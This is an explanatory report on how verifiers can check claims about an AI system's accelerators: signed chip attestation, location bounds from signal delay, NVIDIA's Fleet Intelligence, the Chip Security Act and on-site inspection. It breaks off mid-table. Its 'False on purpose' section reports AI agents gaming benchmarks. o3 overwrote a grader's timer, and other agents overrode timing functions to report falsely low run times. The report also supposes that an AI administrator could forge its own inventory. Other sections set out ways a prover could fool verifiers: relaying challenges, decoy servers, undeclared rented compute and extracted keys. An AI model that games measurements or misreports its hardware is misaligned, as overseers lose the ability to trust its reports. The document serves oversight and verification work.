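# Verifying an AI System's Claims About Its Own Hardware

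## What a hardware claim says, and why the machine's own word does not settle it

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, often thousands of them. The number of chips largely determines how large a model a system can train, how quickly, and how many copies it can run at once, so anyone who wants to limit the system or rent time on it will want to know how much hardware it has. The easiest way to find out is to ask, but the answer will come from the organisation that runs the machines, software on the machines, or an AI system that administers them, and it may be mistaken or deliberately misleading. Verifying a hardware claim means checking it without relying on whoever made it.

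The chips are *accelerators*, designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Many descend from graphics processors, which is why they are commonly called GPUs. An ordinary processor has a few general-purpose cores, while a GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at the same time, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). A *server* holds several accelerators, commonly eight, together with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A *cluster* is a group of servers on a shared fast network, so that they can work on a single task.

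NVIDIA lists its H200, a widely used data-centre accelerator, with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which the chip can read at 4.8 terabytes per second, and a maximum power draw of 700 watts. Direct links between neighbouring chips, called NVLink, carry 900 GB per second. For the DGX H200, a server with eight of these accelerators, NVIDIA gives 1,128 GB of accelerator memory in total and a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts. The accelerators account for at most 5.6 kilowatts of that, and the rest is for fans, processors, network cards and other components.

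### The parts of a hardware claim

A *hardware claim* states how many accelerators a system has, what kind they are, how they are connected, where they are, and what they can do. These parts can be true or false independently, so it helps to separate them before checking any of them.

A hardware claim starts with the number and type of chips, but a product name may not fully specify the type. NVIDIA sells two versions of the H200, so a claim of "1,024 H200s" is ambiguous. The plug-in card version draws up to 600 watts instead of 700, and its listed speed in one common low-precision number format is about 16 per cent lower. Memory matters separately from speed because it limits how large a model fits on a given set of chips.

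The links between accelerators determine whether a thousand of them amount to one large machine or many small ones. Inside a server, NVLink moves 900 GB per second. The network cards that join one DGX H200 to the next each run at up to 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, and an ordinary internet connection is hundreds of times slower still. Training a large model requires constant traffic between chips, so accelerators in scattered places are much less useful for training than the same accelerators in one hall. Location also determines whose law applies and whether an inspector can get access.

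A hardware claim can also cover use over time. A count gives only the number of chips at one moment, and in principle a thousand accelerators can do in a month what thirty thousand do in a day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, therefore defines large-scale use by both number and duration, as thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

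### Prover and verifier

The *prover* makes a claim, and the *verifier* checks it without relying on the prover's word. A prover need not be hostile. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) starts from an operator who wants outsiders to believe him, and defines verifiability as the ability to make checkable claims to third parties about how a data centre is configured and what it does. But an honest operator and a dishonest one make the same claim, so the verifier needs a procedure that can tell them apart.

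In the simpler case, the prover is an organisation that reports on its own machines. The technicians who installed the servers, the accountants who paid for them and whoever pays the electricity bill all know something about the hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore count staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the possible layers of verification, but caution that their value depends on how many accomplices a cheating operator has and how loyal they are.

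Verification is harder when an AI system both administers the machines and writes the report. Such a system may start and stop servers, assign work to them and maintain the inventory without a person reading the logs. It needs few human accomplices, possibly none, for anything it can do in software, but it needs people or a delivery firm to move a server. It may also deceive the operator. If a company passes on its AI administrator's inventory in good faith, the company's signature gives the verifier no independent evidence that the inventory is correct.

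Both cases produce a *self-report*, meaning any figure that reaches the verifier through hardware or software the prover controls. A live dashboard and a signed letter are both self-reports.

### How software finds out what it runs on

Programs cannot inspect a chip directly. When a server starts, its built-in firmware polls the internal connectors, and each device returns a code for its maker and model. The operating system then loads a *driver*, the program that all other software uses to communicate with the device, and the driver reads details such as memory size, serial number and temperature. The next layer, according to NVIDIA's guide to the H100 version of its DGX server, includes a program that manages all the GPUs in a machine and can manage those in a whole data centre, and a separate management controller with its own network socket. The top layer is an inventory database, which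 combines data from the servers with details that technicians typed in, such as the rack and hall.

The reported figure can differ from the actual hardware at each of these steps. Cloud operators commonly insert a *virtualisation layer*, software that presents each customer with virtual machines in place of the physical ones. It can divide a single H200 into as many as seven instances of 18 GB each. A program running inside one instance can detect only that small part of the chip. If 1,024 H200s were each divided into seven, someone who mistook instances for chips could honestly report 7,168 accelerators.

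Monfared and colleagues point out that anyone with administrator rights over the host, the computer that contains the accelerators, can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the GPU itself, and that even a high-end accelerator like the H100 has no sealed log of its use. They separate four situations by what a verifier may trust: neither the host nor the GPU; only a protected area on the host; both, through a vendor's secure channel; or the host but not the GPU. A bare self-report belongs to the first situation. A verifier has reason to move it to another only if there is evidence from outside the prover's control, or an attestation that the device signs with a key held inside it.

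### What an AI can know about its own hardware

A language model runs above all these layers and receives its input as text. If that text contains no hardware details, the model can draw only on what its training data contained about systems like itself. If it has a tool that queries the driver, it receives what the driver returns.

A model might still be able to detect its hardware through some effect on its own computation. No published test appears to have asked models for the type or number of chips they run on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) mentions early tests that asked models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. The nearest recent experiment concerns *quantisation*, which means storing a model's internal numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) reduced four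 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from 16 bits to 8 and to 4. They asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and what its bit-width was, using 240 question patterns with the order of the answers shuffled.

The 8-bit versions' answers did not differ meaningfully from the originals'. Some 4-bit models reported quantisation more often, but the effect varied so much between models and quantisation methods that the researchers attributed it to general damage. Showing the models their own earlier output did not help. However, a simple statistical classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly after the first quantised layer (guessing would score 33 per cent). The researchers also trained the models to report their own bit-width from these activations, and this worked until they switched to a quantisation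 method that the training had not covered.

These were fairly small models answering without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may do better. But chip count looks harder for a model to detect than quantisation, which uses fewer bits and so changes the numbers that pass through the model. Adding a second hall of accelerators doesn't change the computation in the first, so even perfect introspection would not reveal it.

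Speed is the property of hardware that a model might most plausibly notice, and Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested whether models can judge it. Writing 200 tokens of code (a token is a word or piece of a word) might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU and 20 on a consumer card, and nothing in the prompt shows which one is running the model. Across 68 tasks, GPT-5's advance estimates of its own running time were too high by a median factor of 6.1, and GPT-4o's by 3.6. Two small open models guessed too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real durations. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that 8-second tasks had taken 42 seconds. Models also misjudge how much text they will process. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents predicted their own token use with modest accuracy and systematically guessed too low.

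An agent with access to a clock doesn't need to guess, and models newer than GPT-5 are in use. But the clock helps only as far as the verifier can trust it. A model can also make poor use of the evidence it has, so its sincere report about its surroundings can be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed a set of security incidents in 2026, it found that its model Claude tended to disregard or misread signs that it was operating on the real internet.

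### False on purpose

A hardware claim can also be deliberately false. No documented case in this literature involves an AI system forging an inventory of its own accelerators, but there are well-measured cases of a closely related act, AI systems tampering with the timing of their own work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR asked o3 to write a fast *kernel*, a small program that runs on an accelerator. In one run, o3 copied the answer that the grader had already computed and interfered with the measurement, so that its program seemed to take almost no time. METR found that o3 had either overwritten the grader's timer or copied the grader's answer in 6 of 24 runs of the kernel task. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan in the run described above fitted the user's intention,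 it answered no every time. On another task, adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

The behaviour continued after o3. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, tested a group of AI agents on 235 kernel problems. Automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5 per cent of the total, for gaming the benchmark. In 134 of these (3.3 per cent of all submissions) the code overrode the timing functions to report a falsely low running time, and in 100 more it hid work where the timer did not record it. These counts cover only what the checks caught. To make the timer unreliable, the submitted code needed only to run in the same environment as the code that measured it.

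*CANN Bench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, turns this experience into a rule that the evaluator must keep control of the measurement path. An AI system that administers a cluster breaks this rule from the start, because it has far more control over its machines' meters, logs and inventory than those agents had over a benchmark's timer. The agents in these tests were chasing a score, and their behavior does not show that such a system would lie about its hardware, but it does show that a verifier cannot dismiss the possibility as far-fetched.

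### "At least this much" and "no more than this much"

Lin and colleagues had one defence that did not depend on catching the trick. For each problem, they calculated the shortest time the chip could need, given its peak speed and memory bandwidth, and treated any faster result as a reason for an audit. Such a limit can expose an exaggerated claim of speed, but not a machine that understates its hardware, because a fast machine can always run slowly.

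The same asymmetry governs hardware claims in general. Suppose that one accelerator of the stated kind can do at most *r* operations per second, and that the verifier sets a fresh task of *W* operations and receives the correct result after *T* seconds. Then the number *N* of accelerators at work must satisfy

*N* ≥ *W* / (*r* × *T*).

If the prover has no faster kind of chip and no shortcut through the task, it cannot push the right-hand side above the true number, but it can make it as small as it likes. A prover with 2,000 accelerators can run the task on 1,024 and use the others for something else, and the verifier will see the same *W* and *T* as if there were only 1,024. Doing the work therefore proves a minimum number of accelerators, not a maximum.

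In the test that Monfared and colleagues built, the verifier sends computing tasks in rounds and averages the response times. It accepts the claim of a minimum rate if the average is short enough, so a GPU cannot fail for being too capable.

Even the easier half can be checked only approximately, because real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. If 1,024 accelerators work at 90 per cent of *r*, the formula proves only that at least 922 are present, and 960 accelerators at 96 per cent could do the same work. To detect that 64 chips are missing, a verifier needs to know the achievable speed to within a few per cent.

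To verify that a system has no more than a stated amount of hardware, the verifier has to prove an absence, either by searching every place where more hardware could be or by finding a quantity that any extra hardware would change. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from establishing that no undeclared computing exists. The second goal requires accounting for all use of the known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. They think states could eventually do all of this, but in 2025 they judged that methods on the chip, and devices attached to it, would probably remain open to circumvention until research had advanced considerably.

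How much of this a verifier needs depends on the purpose. A customer who rents 1,024 accelerators wants to confirm that there are at least that many, while a regulator enforcing a ceiling wants to confirm that the total doesn't exceed it. Verifying a claim of "exactly 1,024" requires showing that there are no fewer and no more.

### An example facility

An imaginary prover claims that its AI system runs on exactly 1,024 H200 accelerators, in 128 servers of eight, all in one hall. It also claims that a single link of 1 gigabit per second connects the hall to the outside world, and that the system has no other accelerators available to it.

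According to NVIDIA's figures for the DGX H200, the hall holds about 144 terabytes of accelerator memory, and its servers draw at most about 1.31 megawatts, of which the accelerators account for up to 0.72. Cooling and network switches add to that. The 700-watt limit on each accelerator is configurable, so a prover can run below these maximums. The outside link is very slow compared with the network inside the hall, where the eight network cards of a single server can together move 3,200 times as much data per second. At full speed, the outside link would need about 19 minutes to carry the contents of one accelerator's memory and more than 13 days to carry the contents of all of them.

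The claim could be false in three ways, and in each case the prover's own inventory database can still show 1,024.

| Version | H200s at work in the hall | Accelerators at work elsewhere | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 1,024 | 0 | Nothing |
| Decoys | 960 | 64 | Location, links and use of 64 chips |
| Extra servers | 1,088 | 0 | The number |
| Rented capacity | 1,024 | Unknown | "No other accelerators" |

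With decoys, eight of the 128 servers are empty shells or contain something cheaper, and their 64 real accelerators run at another site. The purchase records still match the claim because the prover owns all 1,024 H200s. The verifier could expose the gap by demanding work from the machines in the hall, if its margin of error is smaller than the 6.25 per cent of accelerators that are missing.

With extra servers, the hall holds 136 machines instead of 128. This version passes every test that checks for at least the claimed capacity. The eight extra machines draw up to 82 kilowatts at full load and take up floor space, so the evidence against the claim is all in one building.

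With rented capacity, the hall is exactly as the prover described it, so an inspector could count every chip there correctly and find nothing wrong. The system sends jobs over the outside link to a commercial cloud provider and collects the results. The rented machines are *undeclared compute*, hardware that the prover owns, rents or can reach but has left out of its claim. A link of 1 gigabit per second is poorly suited to the constant traffic of joint training, but it can carry a megabyte of instructions in about eight milliseconds, and a megabyte is enough to start a very large job elsewhere.

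## Signed reports from the chips: what attestation proves and where it fails

An attestation is harder to fake than an inventory database because the accelerator signs the report on its own identity and configuration. The report still travels through the prover's servers and network, but software there can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

### How a chip signs a report

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers. The *private key* makes signatures and has to stay secret, while anyone with the *public key* can check them. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) starts from a device with a unique key pair built into it. The paper comes from the Trusted Computing Group, which writes industry standards for this kind of hardware. With each device, the maker issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine product. The key that signs the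 certificate usually has its own certificate, signed with another key that the maker guards more closely. This *certificate chain* ends in a root certificate, which the verifier should get from the maker by a route the prover doesn't control.

To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a *nonce*, a random number the verifier has never used before. The chip then takes measurements of itself, which are *hashes* (short fingerprints calculated from longer pieces of data) of its firmware and settings. Changing a single bit of the firmware produces a completely different hash. The chip puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it. Without the nonce, a prover could save valid reports and resubmit them for years after selling the chip.

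The verifier follows the certificates up to the root, checks the signature, looks for its own nonce in the report, and compares the measurements with the values that approved firmware should produce. NVIDIA generates these reference values for its GPUs when it builds the firmware. Its Remote Attestation Service makes the comparison and returns a pass or fail.

Someone also has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs the reports in a place nobody checks. A cloud customer can refuse to send its data to a machine that fails attestation. A regulator would need some equivalent power, such as withholding the next shipment of chips.

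Attestation depends on a *root of trust*, the component that the verifier has to trust before anything it signs counts as evidence. On an accelerator, this is the key and the circuits and code that protect it. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, instead of the prover, never to have issued a certificate for a device that doesn't exist and, if the verifier uses the manufacturer's checking service, to return truthful results.

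### What a report contains and what it leaves out

A GPU's report identifies the individual chip and its model, lists its firmware and driver versions, and shows whether debugging features are switched off. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that cloud providers show customers a few such facts: that the device comes from a trusted vendor, has the right serial number, and runs the intended software.

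Attestation settles some questions about the example facility because each chip has its own key, and the verifier can count keys. An operator who mistook 7,168 virtual instances for accelerators would still have only 1,024 different keys to show. An empty server shell has no key, and a cheaper chip relabelled as an H200 has no certificate identifying it as one. If the prover answers fresh challenges with signatures from 1,024 different H200 keys, it can reach at least 1,024 genuine H200s.

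Showing that the prover can reach a chip is weaker than showing that the chip is in the hall. The prover's software relays the challenges, so it can send some of them to chips in another building or chips that belong to someone else. A report has no field for the chip's owner, and a borrowed chip signs reports just as a purchased one does.

A report also gives no information about chips the verifier doesn't know of. In the version with extra servers, the prover presents 1,024 of its 1,088 accelerators, and every report is valid. In the version with rented capacity, the hall's reports are valid and complete, but none of them cover the rented machines. The decoy version also passes because all 1,024 chips are genuine, although 64 of them are elsewhere. Attestation alone therefore can't rule out any of the false versions of the claim.

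A report on the chip's firmware also doesn't show what the chip is working on. An accelerator training a forbidden model can return the same measurements as an idle one. Some systems also measure the software that uses the chip. In *confidential computing*, the processor encrypts a running virtual machine's data in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the host's operating system can't read or change. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks such a virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together, and lists the H100 and the newer B200 among the supported chips. But a hash only identifies the software. As the Trusted Computing Group notes, it becomes meaningful when it is tied to something like an audit, so that the customer knows whether anyone has reviewed the code. Because auditing every piece of software is impossible, the group suggests that vendors pay for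 one audit that all customers can rely on, or publish the deployed programs where anyone can inspect them.

The links between chips are another gap, though it is narrowing. NVIDIA's attestation began with individual GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered the harder task of attesting a whole rack of the later Vera Rubin generation, treating dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose encrypted connections between components to confirm which accelerators work together. A verifier could use these connections to test a claim about a cluster's size, but only for the machines that take part, and would learn nothing about a separate cluster nearby.

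### Location from signal delay

A report doesn't include a trustworthy location, but the verifier can learn something about the chip's distance from how quickly the report arrives. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A *landmark server* at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. Satellite positioning can't replace this method because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

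Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that the answer arrives *T* milliseconds after the challenge left, and that the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to prepare it. The signal has to go there and back, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × (*T* − *p*) / 2 kilometres.

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds and the verifier makes no allowance for the chip's own work (*p* = 0), the chip is within 1,000 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out China, which is more than 1,900 km away at its nearest. A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. The limit is then 1,500 km, which still rules out China.

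Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer than the limit. But setting the allowance *p* too high makes the limit too small. If the verifier subtracts 20 milliseconds for signing and the prover can sign in 15, the chip can be 500 km beyond the calculated limit. Setting *p* to zero is always safe, but if signing is slow, the resulting circle may cover half a continent.

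A prover can delay its answer but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast answer is evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer is hardly evidence of anything, because the chip might be abroad or in the next street behind a congested router.

Suppose the verifier puts a landmark in the same city as the example hall and requires an answer within 5 milliseconds, after a safe allowance for signing time. Every chip that passes is within 500 km. The results for the example facility depend on where the accelerators missing from the decoys went.

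| Version | Valid reports shown | Result of the delay check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 1,024 | All can pass |
| Decoys, with 64 chips 100 km away | 1,024 | All can pass |
| Decoys, with 64 chips 3,000 km away | 1,024 | 64 fail: the signal alone takes 30 ms |
| Extra servers | 1,024 of 1,088 | All can pass |
| Rented capacity | 1,024 | All can pass |

So the method suits export control, where the question is which country a chip is in. It is much too coarse to verify that 1,024 accelerators are in one hall, because the signal delays to two buildings 10 km apart differ by only a tenth of a millisecond.

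IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a version of the method that needs only new software would likely cost less than $1 million, including several years of upkeep. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Both sums are very small compared with the price of the chips, but they are consistent with each other only if most landmarks run on existing servers. That may be realistic, because a demonstration with H100 chips used servers rented from Google.

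Critics doubt that location verification would work at scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, calls location technology for chips brittle and untested, and argues that evaders could easily fool methods that rely on a device to report its own location. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports location checks, accepts in *The Chip Security Act* that checks built in software or firmware are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware would be, but replies that a smuggler who fills a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That reply is weaker if one firmware flaw works on every chip of a model, because faking each additional chip's location would then take almost no extra effort.

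### Chips that do not answer

A chip can sign a report only when it has power, a working driver and a path to the verifier. An accelerator in a warehouse has none of these. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore warns that delay checks give limited visibility during shipping and storage, before deployment. The verifier also can't distinguish a chip that its owner has switched off from one running at full power on an isolated network, because neither can send it a report.

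A chip's failure to respond is more informative if the verifier knows which chips should respond. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips. If the register lists 1,088 H200s under the prover's name and only 1,024 respond, the verifier can ask to see the other 64, though it still doesn't know whether they are broken, in storage, sold or in use. A register also relies on the names in the paperwork. Grunewald says that smuggling usually involves re-export by a shell company or distributor that legally imported the GPUs into a third country. The missing chips would then be registered to a company that may no longer exist.

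Attestation can also fail when nobody is cheating. The Trusted Computing Group worries about the effect on operators, because one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. Suppose each chip's daily report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for purely technical reasons. A facility with 1,024 accelerators would then expect about one failure a day, and every chip would pass on only 36 per cent of days. A verifier who treats each failure as cheating will accuse an honest prover within the week, but one who ignores a few failures a day lets a dishonest prover misuse a few chips. The rules therefore have to set a tolerance from the start. Repeated failures by the same chip deserve more attention than the same number spread across many chips.

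### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA offers data-centre customers Fleet Intelligence, a free service that uses attestation. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 as a management tool and made it generally available in May 2026. The operator installs an *agent*, a small program, on each GPU server. NVIDIA says the agent only reads data and does not change the machine's configuration. The agent collects *telemetry* (readings that machines produce about themselves, such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors) and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator sees a live inventory of its GPUs, grouped by site.

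The agent also fetches signed measurements from the GPUs and forwards them to the Remote Attestation Service. These checks run daily or on demand, and the results appear in the same inventory. A verifier should give the signed measurements much more weight than the telemetry. The telemetry passes through a host that the prover administers, so it is only a self-report. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so anyone can see what an unmodified agent does, but this doesn't prove that the prover is running one. The host can't alter the signed measurements undetected unless it obtains the signing key.

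Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The example hall's H200s are Hopper chips. The operator could install the agent on all 128 servers and give the verifier a detailed, continuous self-report, but signed evidence from the H200s would require another method, such as the confidential-computing checks that NVIDIA developed first for Hopper.

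On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA presented it as a secure way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance, and said that it already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company also promised to continue its checks at customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that NVIDIA had begun earlier that month to require Southeast Asian firms to enrol if they wanted to become official cloud partners.

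One hundred thousand GPUs is a lot for a year-old tool, but O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest data centres then under construction would each house hundreds of thousands. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the 100,000 figure gives an idea of how widely the tool has spread but doesn't measure how well it works against diversion.

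NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement and didn't specify how audits would establish location. Tom's Hardware describes software that estimates position from telemetry and network delay, and adds that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published enforcement procedure or penalty. A verifier would want to know how much of a location estimate comes from timed, signed answers and how much from data the customer supplies, because only the timed answers remain reliable if the customer is dishonest.

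### The Chip Security Act and the December hearings

In the United States, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would legally require checks of this kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks through a trusted landmark server. It also allowed other mechanisms. These options provide evidence of widely varying strength. A certificate from the company that operates the chips is close to a self-report, even though the draft requires the company to show that it has continuous and secure control.

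The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and described its tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it. Two weeks later, NVIDIA promoted Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to comply, which makes his account easier to believe, although a tool that runs on willing customers' servers does less than one that holds up against smugglers.

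The bill was close to passage at the start of December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, giving it the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

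The act would help locate chips but would not switch them off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or *geofencing*, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A diverted chip could therefore keep working after the authorities noticed it was missing.

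NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee on the same day. He conceded that computers containing NVIDIA chips had been smuggled into China, but said the company had never knowingly diverted its technology. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a complicated supply chain and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. In November, Huang had said that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". At the hearing, he said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He also said that NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed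 on a no-sale list after some of NVIDIA's inspections were blocked.

House members had interviewed Teter behind closed doors the day before. One of them, Gregory Meeks, concluded that the company had "no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). That is a political opponent's reading of a private interview. Huang's own testimony, however, is enough to show verifiers a limit of the root of trust. NVIDIA can say with authority whether a key belongs to one of its chips, but by its chief executive's account it often doesn't know where the chip is.

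In a separate case, Tom's Hardware reports that American prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, using falsified paperwork and dummy server shells while the genuine machines went onward after inspections. The alleged scheme is the decoy version of the example facility at a much larger scale. A dummy shell could not have answered a fresh challenge, but if someone had relayed the challenge to the real chips in China, they could have answered it, and only the delay would have revealed the relay.

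### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Everything so far assumes that the private key stays inside the chip and that the protected areas stay protected. Attestation was developed largely to protect cloud customers from hackers in the host's software and curious administrators. The verifier of a hardware claim has a harder opponent, because the prover owns the machine, can open it, and can keep it in a laboratory indefinitely.

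In 2025, university researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, known as Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server, because they placed a small device between a processor and its memory modules. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000. With WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel server processors. A signature therefore no longer proved that a protected environment had produced the report, which is the guarantee that matters most to a distant verifier. Intel and AMD, whose processors the research covered, replied that their products were not designed to resist attacks on memory by someone with physical access.

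That reply is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but it gives a verifier no assurance when the prover employs them.

None of the three attacks extracted the key inside a GPU, so they do not show that anyone can forge an H200's identity. They matter more for claims about what a machine is running, because in confidential computing the processor's report attests to the environment that uses the GPU. TEE.fail showed that a forged processor report also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing. A verifier should therefore trust the claim "this is a genuine H200" more than the claim "this H200 is running the approved software".

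If a prover did extract its GPUs' keys, attestation would no longer prove that it has at least a given number of chips. A prover with 1,024 accelerators could sell 64, keep copies of their keys, and still show 1,024 valid reports. An ordinary computer near the landmark could use the copied keys to answer in time to pass the delay check. Claims about a maximum number of chips would be unaffected, because attestation never supported them. The prover would have to extract a key from each chip it wanted to fake, unless it obtained a key from higher in the certificate chain, which would let it produce valid reports for any number of nonexistent chips.

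Some attacks on attestation don't require physical access. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that side-channel attacks, in which a malicious host uses subtle leakage to infer or influence what happens in a protected area, remain a risk. It also mentions flaws that could make a device misreport its own state. The usual remedy is to update the firmware and have the verifier refuse reports from the old version. This works if the maker can fix the flaw in software and the verifier hears about it.

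O'Gara and colleagues consider robust tamper protection essential for such mechanisms to withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and list it as an open problem. Cankaya is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to give full assurance against a highly capable attacker whose methods are unknown, so he assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment throughout.

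### Whose chip would both sides trust?

Even if nobody could extract a key or alter a chip after it left the factory, the verifier would still need to trust the factory. An American regulator checking a foreign cloud company can probably accept NVIDIA's signature, or at least has legal power over NVIDIA. A Chinese regulator checking an American data centre has no such assurance, and American officials would have the same difficulty with a report signed by a Chinese-made accelerator. The Trusted Computing Group makes a similar point about a milder case, in which a state compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software and the customer learns nothing useful from an opaque hash.

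A prover may also distrust the verifier, fearing that a foreign verifier's chip will steal its secrets. Transformer notes that Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of NVIDIA's chips as plans for location tracking advanced, and that the company responded with a self-report, stating that the chips contained no kill switches or hidden back doors.

Tampering is hard to find by inspecting the chip, because a modern processor has billions of transistors and an attacker in the supply chain needs to change very few of them. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites research showing that an attacker can sabotage a circuit by altering its *dopants*, the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron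 microscope. If the altered circuit supplies the random numbers from which the chip makes its keys, whoever ordered the change might later be able to guess those keys.

Arms-control researchers met the same problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead is real, but the host country won't reveal how it works. An electronic device could take the secret measurements and display only "yes" or "no", but the inspector must trust that the host hasn't rigged the answer, and the host must trust that the device won't leak the measurements. According to Cankaya, researchers have worked on this for three decades without succeeding on anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

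An AI accelerator is far more complex than those devices, so Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors or accelerators that two rival states could both trust. His paper is a working draft that invites correction. O'Gara and colleagues give mechanisms inside the chip a larger role, partly because they also consider export control and companies that want to prove their own good conduct, where the verifier can often rely on the chip's maker. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies act together to deceive another government.

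A country can make its own chip supply chain safer. Cankaya mentions hardened chips already used in air-defence networks, but says that securing even the processors in a network device well enough to satisfy one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Two rivals could each use a chip they trust from their own supply chain and compare the results, so they would not need a chip that both trust.

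## Inspecting the site: counting, identifying and sampling the machines

An inspector on site can see that a server is empty without relying on a trusted chip. A visit also shows which building the machines are in, while signal delay is too coarse to locate them that precisely. Inspectors can also check machines on isolated networks, which never answer remote challenges. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives this as one reason to allow on-site audits under the Chip Security Act.

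In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how rival states could check each other. They judge that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that secure location checks on the chips themselves were at least two years away. The main drawback of inspection is political, because governments and companies have to let outsiders into some of their most sensitive buildings.

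An inspection of the example facility could follow this order:

| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
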